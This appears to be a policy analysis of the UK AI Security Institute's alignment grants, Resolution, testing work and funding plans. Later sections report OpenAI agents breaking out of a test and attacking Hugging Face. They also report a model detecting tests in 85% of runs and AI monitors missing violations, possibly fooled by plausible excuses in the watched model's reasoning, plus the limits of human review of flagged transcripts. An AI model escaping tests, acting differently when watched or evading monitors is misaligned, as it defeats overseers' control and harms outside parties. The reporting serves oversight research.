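The main change is that AI models will do more of the work. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI's alignment team had bet on "field building", meaning getting more people to work on alignment, and that Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". Resolution will spend heavily on AI models that search for proofs and run experiments, while people decide which questions are worth pursuing. Resolution says it isn't confident this will work in time, partly because some of the models' mistakes will be very hard to catch.

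Resolution considered joining an AI company, which would have given it better access to models, but chose to stay independent so that it could speak out if it found alignment harder than companies believed. Clark welcomed this in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, even though Resolution might criticise his own company, Anthropic.

### Why Resolution doesn't replace the second round

Someone who cares only about the total amount of alignment research might think the field gained in 2026. A second round the size of the first would have provided £27 million, while Resolution has at least £80 million for similar questions. The people running Resolution know the subject well and can now work on it full time, without also managing sixty grants.

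But the money goes to different people. The Alignment Project paid economists, physicists and statisticians to work on alignment at their own universities, often with a postdoctoral researcher who would learn the field on the job. Resolution wants experienced researchers, mostly to work in its own teams, and doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that it may unintentionally reduce opportunities for them, partly because the experienced researchers it recruits might otherwise have led new teams. It said it would welcome ideas for postdoc-like jobs elsewhere.

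It could also make hiring harder for the grantees, because Resolution pays well above what universities and non-profits normally offer. A postdoc with a strong record in learning theory can now compare Resolution's salary with the £45,000 to £52,500 that King's College London is offering.

Resolution says its base grant includes a "small" budget for regranting, which it plans to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on infrastructure that the field shares. It hasn't published the amount or explained how to apply. If the budget were 5% of the base grant and all of it went to research projects, it would pay for about nine at the Alignment Project's average cost, far too few to replace the round.

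### What it means for grantees and applicants

Weaker support would most affect teams with two-year grants. A two-year team that started at the beginning of March 2026 still had more than 20 months left when Sequent launched, so nearly all its advice will come from people who stayed at AISI or joined later. An experienced alignment group may hardly notice the difference, but a team new to the field would benefit from a second adviser, perhaps from among the other grantees.

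For teams with short grants, the missing round is the bigger problem. AISI had recommended four to six months for the projects it funded itself. A project that started in March would have finished by the end of August, when a second round would have let the team apply to continue. Without that round, a promising pilot study may end because the postdoc has to find another job. The Canadian teams are better off because CIFAR has offered a possible second year.

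The unluckiest applicants were probably the 41 who were shortlisted in the first round but didn't receive a grant. They had spent weeks on a full proposal with an AISI researcher's help and could have submitted an improved version quickly. Funding them all at the average cost would have taken about £18 million. With their permission, AISI could still share their proposals with Coefficient Giving, Resolution and other funders at almost no expense.

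Most other applicants lost less. The first-stage form asked for only 1,200 words, and they could reuse much of what they wrote for another funder. AISI had never published an opening date or a budget, so a cautious researcher wouldn't have relied on the round. But someone whose contract ended in late 2026 might reasonably have turned down other work after reading an official announcement that applications would open that summer. AISI owed these people an explanation, or at least a decision date.

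They may also have a long wait. The first round took almost seven months from opening to the announcement of awards. If AISI opened a new programme on 1 January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would announce the winners in late July and make the first payments after that.

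## How grantmaking fits with testing models in-house

AISI's grants take up much less staff time than its testing. The two can help each other, because testers learn which problems need research and researchers may invent better tests. But they also compete for some of the same experts, and in November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri advised AISI against becoming a research funder.

### What the testers do

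AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (2026). In a typical test of hacking ability, a model gets a simulated computer network and a goal, such as stealing a file. The testers record whether it succeeds and how skilled a person would need to be to do the same task.

DIGIT reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, so current models are almost certainly well above these levels.

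The result of a test depends on how much computing the tester pays for. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 2% of its attempts. A tester has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in ten attempts, and an 87% chance in a hundred. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Better tests therefore compete with grants for money as well as staff.

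AISI tests companies' models and also does research jointly with some of those companies. It has expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement.

### From a test to a grant and back

In principle, testing and grants form a loop.

1. Testers find a problem that neither they nor the company knows how to fix.
2. AISI includes the problem in a call for proposals.
3. An outside team studies it and reports the results.
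4. AISI turns the results into a new test, recommends a safeguard to companies or advises ministers.

For example, if the ELLIS Institute's probes can reliably detect when a model suspects a test, AISI's testers could discount any good behaviour that appeared when a probe detected suspicion. They could run the probes themselves on a model that anyone can download, but for a closed model, the company would have to share the model's internal activity or run the probes for them, which an ordinary access agreement might not cover.

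The first two steps have some support in the public record. AISI's researchers presented the Challenge Fund as a response to gaps in safety methods, which testing had helped to reveal. The link to testing is weaker for the Alignment Project, because its most detailed questions came from theoretical work rather than from a model failing a test.

There appears to be no published example of the last step. The closest cases are from the Systemic Safety Grants. The Health and Safety Executive can use its findings in its own inspections, but it doesn't need AISI for that. The Alan Turing Institute's team called for a crisis plan, but that is a grantee's advice rather than a policy AISI adopted. AISI's own study of filtering training data addressed a question from the Challenge Fund, but nothing public connects it to a grant.

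It is too early to hold this against the Alignment Project, because most of its teams have published only plans. The systemic safety projects, which were due to finish in February 2026, have had longer to prove useful. AISI may also be keeping some uses secret. If a grantee found a new way to defeat a safeguard, AISI might add it to a confidential test and tell only the companies. It could still publish the number of grants whose results it had used, without describing the results.

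### The grants compared with the rest of AISI

The review of the year in DSIT's annual report gives AISI's staff numbers but not its budget. Staff costs allow a rough comparison between grants and in-house work. If each technical employee costs £150,000 a year, including pension, taxes and equipment, 100 of them cost £15 million a year. The £27 million for the Alignment Project's first round would pay them for almost two years, although AISI's partners supplied much of that money.

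The grants look much smaller when measured by the time AISI's researchers spent on them. The table below gives estimates in days for the first round, up to the end of the projects' first year, with the assumptions in the second column.

| Task | Assumption | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading over 800 short applications | 16 people for one week | 80 |
| Advising 101 shortlisted teams | One day per team | 101 |
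| Following 60 projects for a year | Half a day per project each month | 360 |
| **Total** | | **541** |

At 220 working days a year, this is the work of about two and a half full-time researchers. The estimate leaves out the final reviews and the work of lawyers and finance staff, but it counts every project as a full year, and some were probably shorter.

Two and a half people is under 3% of AISI's technical staff. At £150,000 per person per year, £27 million would pay for 180 person-years of work, so the grants fund far more research than AISI's staff could do in the time they spend on them, even if that time is three times the estimate. But nearly all of it comes from the alignment team, which had 16 members when AISI made the awards. Two and a half people was about 15% of that team, and the share has been higher since several of its researchers left to found Resolution.

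### Outside research in the October 2026 spending plan

The government's AI plan of 24 October 2026 includes money that could pay for outside research, but none of it is labelled as AISI grants. *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026) totals the plan's separate allocations at £621 million. The following allocations are the most relevant to researchers.

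| Allocation | Amount | Possible use for outside research |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Covers testing, research and technical standards, with no published split |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A new laboratory, tracking of dangerous pathogens, and medical countermeasures |
| Research and procurement | £60 million | Some research, not specifically on safety |
| Challenge fund within the National Cyber Shield | £25 million | Work by British AI and cyber security innovators |
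| AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years | Economic research |
| AI challenge prize | £15 million | Prize money rather than grants |

The plan also mentions £10 million a year for research into how AI affects jobs and industry, but it has no separate budget for alignment. AISI could pay for alignment research from the £120 million, and even a tenth of that sum would fund about 27 projects at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. But AISI would have to choose to spend that money on alignment rather than on more testing. The plan doesn't appear to specify how many years the £120 million covers, so the yearly amount could be anywhere from the full sum to a small part of it.

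The Budget that followed put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, defending against cyber-attacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Some of this may overlap with the October plan. The statement lists testing as a purpose but does not mention research grants.

### Why a testing body might make a good funder

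AISI's staff know things about current models that an ordinary panel of professors doesn't. Suppose an applicant wants £200,000 to develop a filter that blocks questions about making weapons. A tester who got past a similar filter last month can see at once whether the new design has the same weakness. A research council could ask the tester for a review, but it would first have to know whom to ask.

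Companies share much of this knowledge in confidence, which makes it harder to use. The tester may know why the filter would fail but be unable to tell the applicant.

AISI can also test grantees' results on models that the grantees can't access, which few other funders could do. For example, AISI could check whether a lie detector like Maya's works on an advanced model before its release, if the developer agreed.

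A government body can also bring rivals together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all back the Alignment Project, and it is hard to imagine any of them paying into a research fund run by one of the others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI as well placed to be an "honest broker" on technical questions, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower, the United States or China. They wanted AISI to use that position for its own research agenda, but it is just as useful for raising money.

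AISI's regular contact with the companies probably made them easier to recruit as backers. The companies may also have joined partly to stay on good terms with the people who test their models.

### Why others might do it better

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, consider AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and worry about overstretching them. They think AISI should concentrate on work where it adds something unique, and give research funding as an example of what to avoid. They write of AISI "becoming" a funder, but it had already been one for more than a year and a half, so their advice is best read as a warning against making grants a larger part of its work.

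The estimate above suggests that grants take few staff hours. The objection is stronger for senior people, who are hard to replace. AISI had fewer of them by autumn 2026. People had left the alignment team, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time post at the end of September to become vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

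Demands on the rest are growing. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent tests. AISI must also publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

Taking money from the companies whose models it tests is a separate problem for AISI. It might, for example, find a serious flaw in an OpenAI model a month before it plans to ask OpenAI for another £5.6 million. The testers may soften their report without being told to if they know that colleagues' projects depend on that funding. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and AISI could reduce the risk by letting another body raise the money.

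That would solve only part of the problem, because the government relies on the same companies elsewhere. For the new biosecurity laboratory, OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is small by comparison.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI work with the public research funder ARIA on one or two "big bets". Their candidates are AI verification (ways to check what developers are doing with their systems) and tools for identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. AISI would help set priorities and lend its technical teams. This would also take staff time, perhaps more per project than a monthly call with a grantee, but staff would spend it on research instead of administration.

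Moving AISI's grants to ARIA would not remove them from the influence of AI companies, because ARIA has its own ties to industry. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his post at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, that September (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). She asked what checks the government had made and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions.

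UKRI is a more obvious place to run these grants than AISI. Its settlement is £38.6 billion over four years, according to DSIT's annual report, which is more than a thousand times the Alignment Project's first round. It already has staff who check budgets, recruit reviewers and pay universities. AISI has also worked with UKRI on the Systemic Safety Grants and on the alignment project at King's College London.

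A sensible division would be for AISI to write the research questions and help choose the projects, while UKRI handled eligibility, contracts, payments and audits. AISI would keep the work that needs its expertise, but it would lose some speed and control, and foreign teams might be harder to include. Whitehall's reorganisation in July 2026 makes this division more natural, because AISI moved to the Cabinet Office while a new department for business and science took on support for research.

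Cavanaugh and Camilleri's argument is persuasive about administration but less so about choosing projects, because nobody else in government is likely to have both AISI's knowledge of the models and its contacts with researchers.

### Seventeen days without new models

AI companies give AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, and only a new law could require them to. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing Politico and the Telegraph, write that access resumed after 17 days.

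A gap of that length could ruin a test. If a company gave AISI a model three weeks before release, losing 17 days would leave only four days. AISI might have time to run its standard tasks but not to investigate anything strange they revealed. The episode also showed that AISI can't always rely on a company's goodwill, since a request from the company's own government can override it.

British politicians had already questioned the voluntary system. In a Commons exchange in May, recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing hadn't stopped Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the approach. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal and that conversations about further policy were continuing. Onwurah asked a similar question in her September letter, after OpenAI's agents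 broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The interruption strengthens the case for paying outside researchers whose work doesn't depend on the newest models, because the government can't be sure of access to those models. An economist at Yale who studies incentives for AI agents doesn't need an unreleased model, and neither does a team that experiments on models anyone can download. Their work could continue through all 17 days, and would continue even if access stopped for a year.

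It gives less support to the argument that AISI should fund the grants. Early access to models is one of AISI's main advantages over UKRI as a funder, and that advantage is worth less if the US government can suspend it. The money could also be at risk, because OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic are all American. A White House that asked them to withhold models could also discourage them from funding a British programme, though there is no sign that it has.

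A law that gave AISI a right to test models would make it less dependent on companies' goodwill, so it could risk annoying them. But AISI would also start to resemble a regulator, and it would face harder questions than it does now about raising research money from the firms it inspects.

### The directors' letter of November 2026

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November about the speed of AI development. Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day and then published the whole letter. Byrne (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

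Neither of these passages concerns research funding, and the detailed German summary of the letter in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) doesn't mention it either. Burnham responded that day with a new cabinet committee, work towards an international agreement, and AISI's standards and testing, but he announced no research grants. His first principle was that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. This is close to the Alignment Project's aim.

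According to ai-monitor's summary of the letter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's test runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. The ELLIS team is studying this problem. AISI awarded the team's grant months earlier, so these results can't have prompted it, but they suggest that AISI chose a useful subject.

The letter also covers the difficulty of using AI to supervise AI. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when it checked only another model's behaviour, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. This may be because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. If so, LawZero's Scientist AI could have the same problem, since it also relies on a checker that reads another system's reasoning.

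People can't easily fill the gap. About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read only about 50 of these. If 1% of the flagged transcripts (1,000) showed real misbehaviour, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Reviewers presumably start with the most suspicious transcripts, but they rely on the monitor to identify them. Better methods of scalable oversight, a large part of the Alignment Project's agenda, would help.

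The letter also makes slow grants harder to defend. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated from companies' internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a two-year project would span what used to be four years of progress. An outside team can't switch to a more urgent question as easily as AISI's own staff can.
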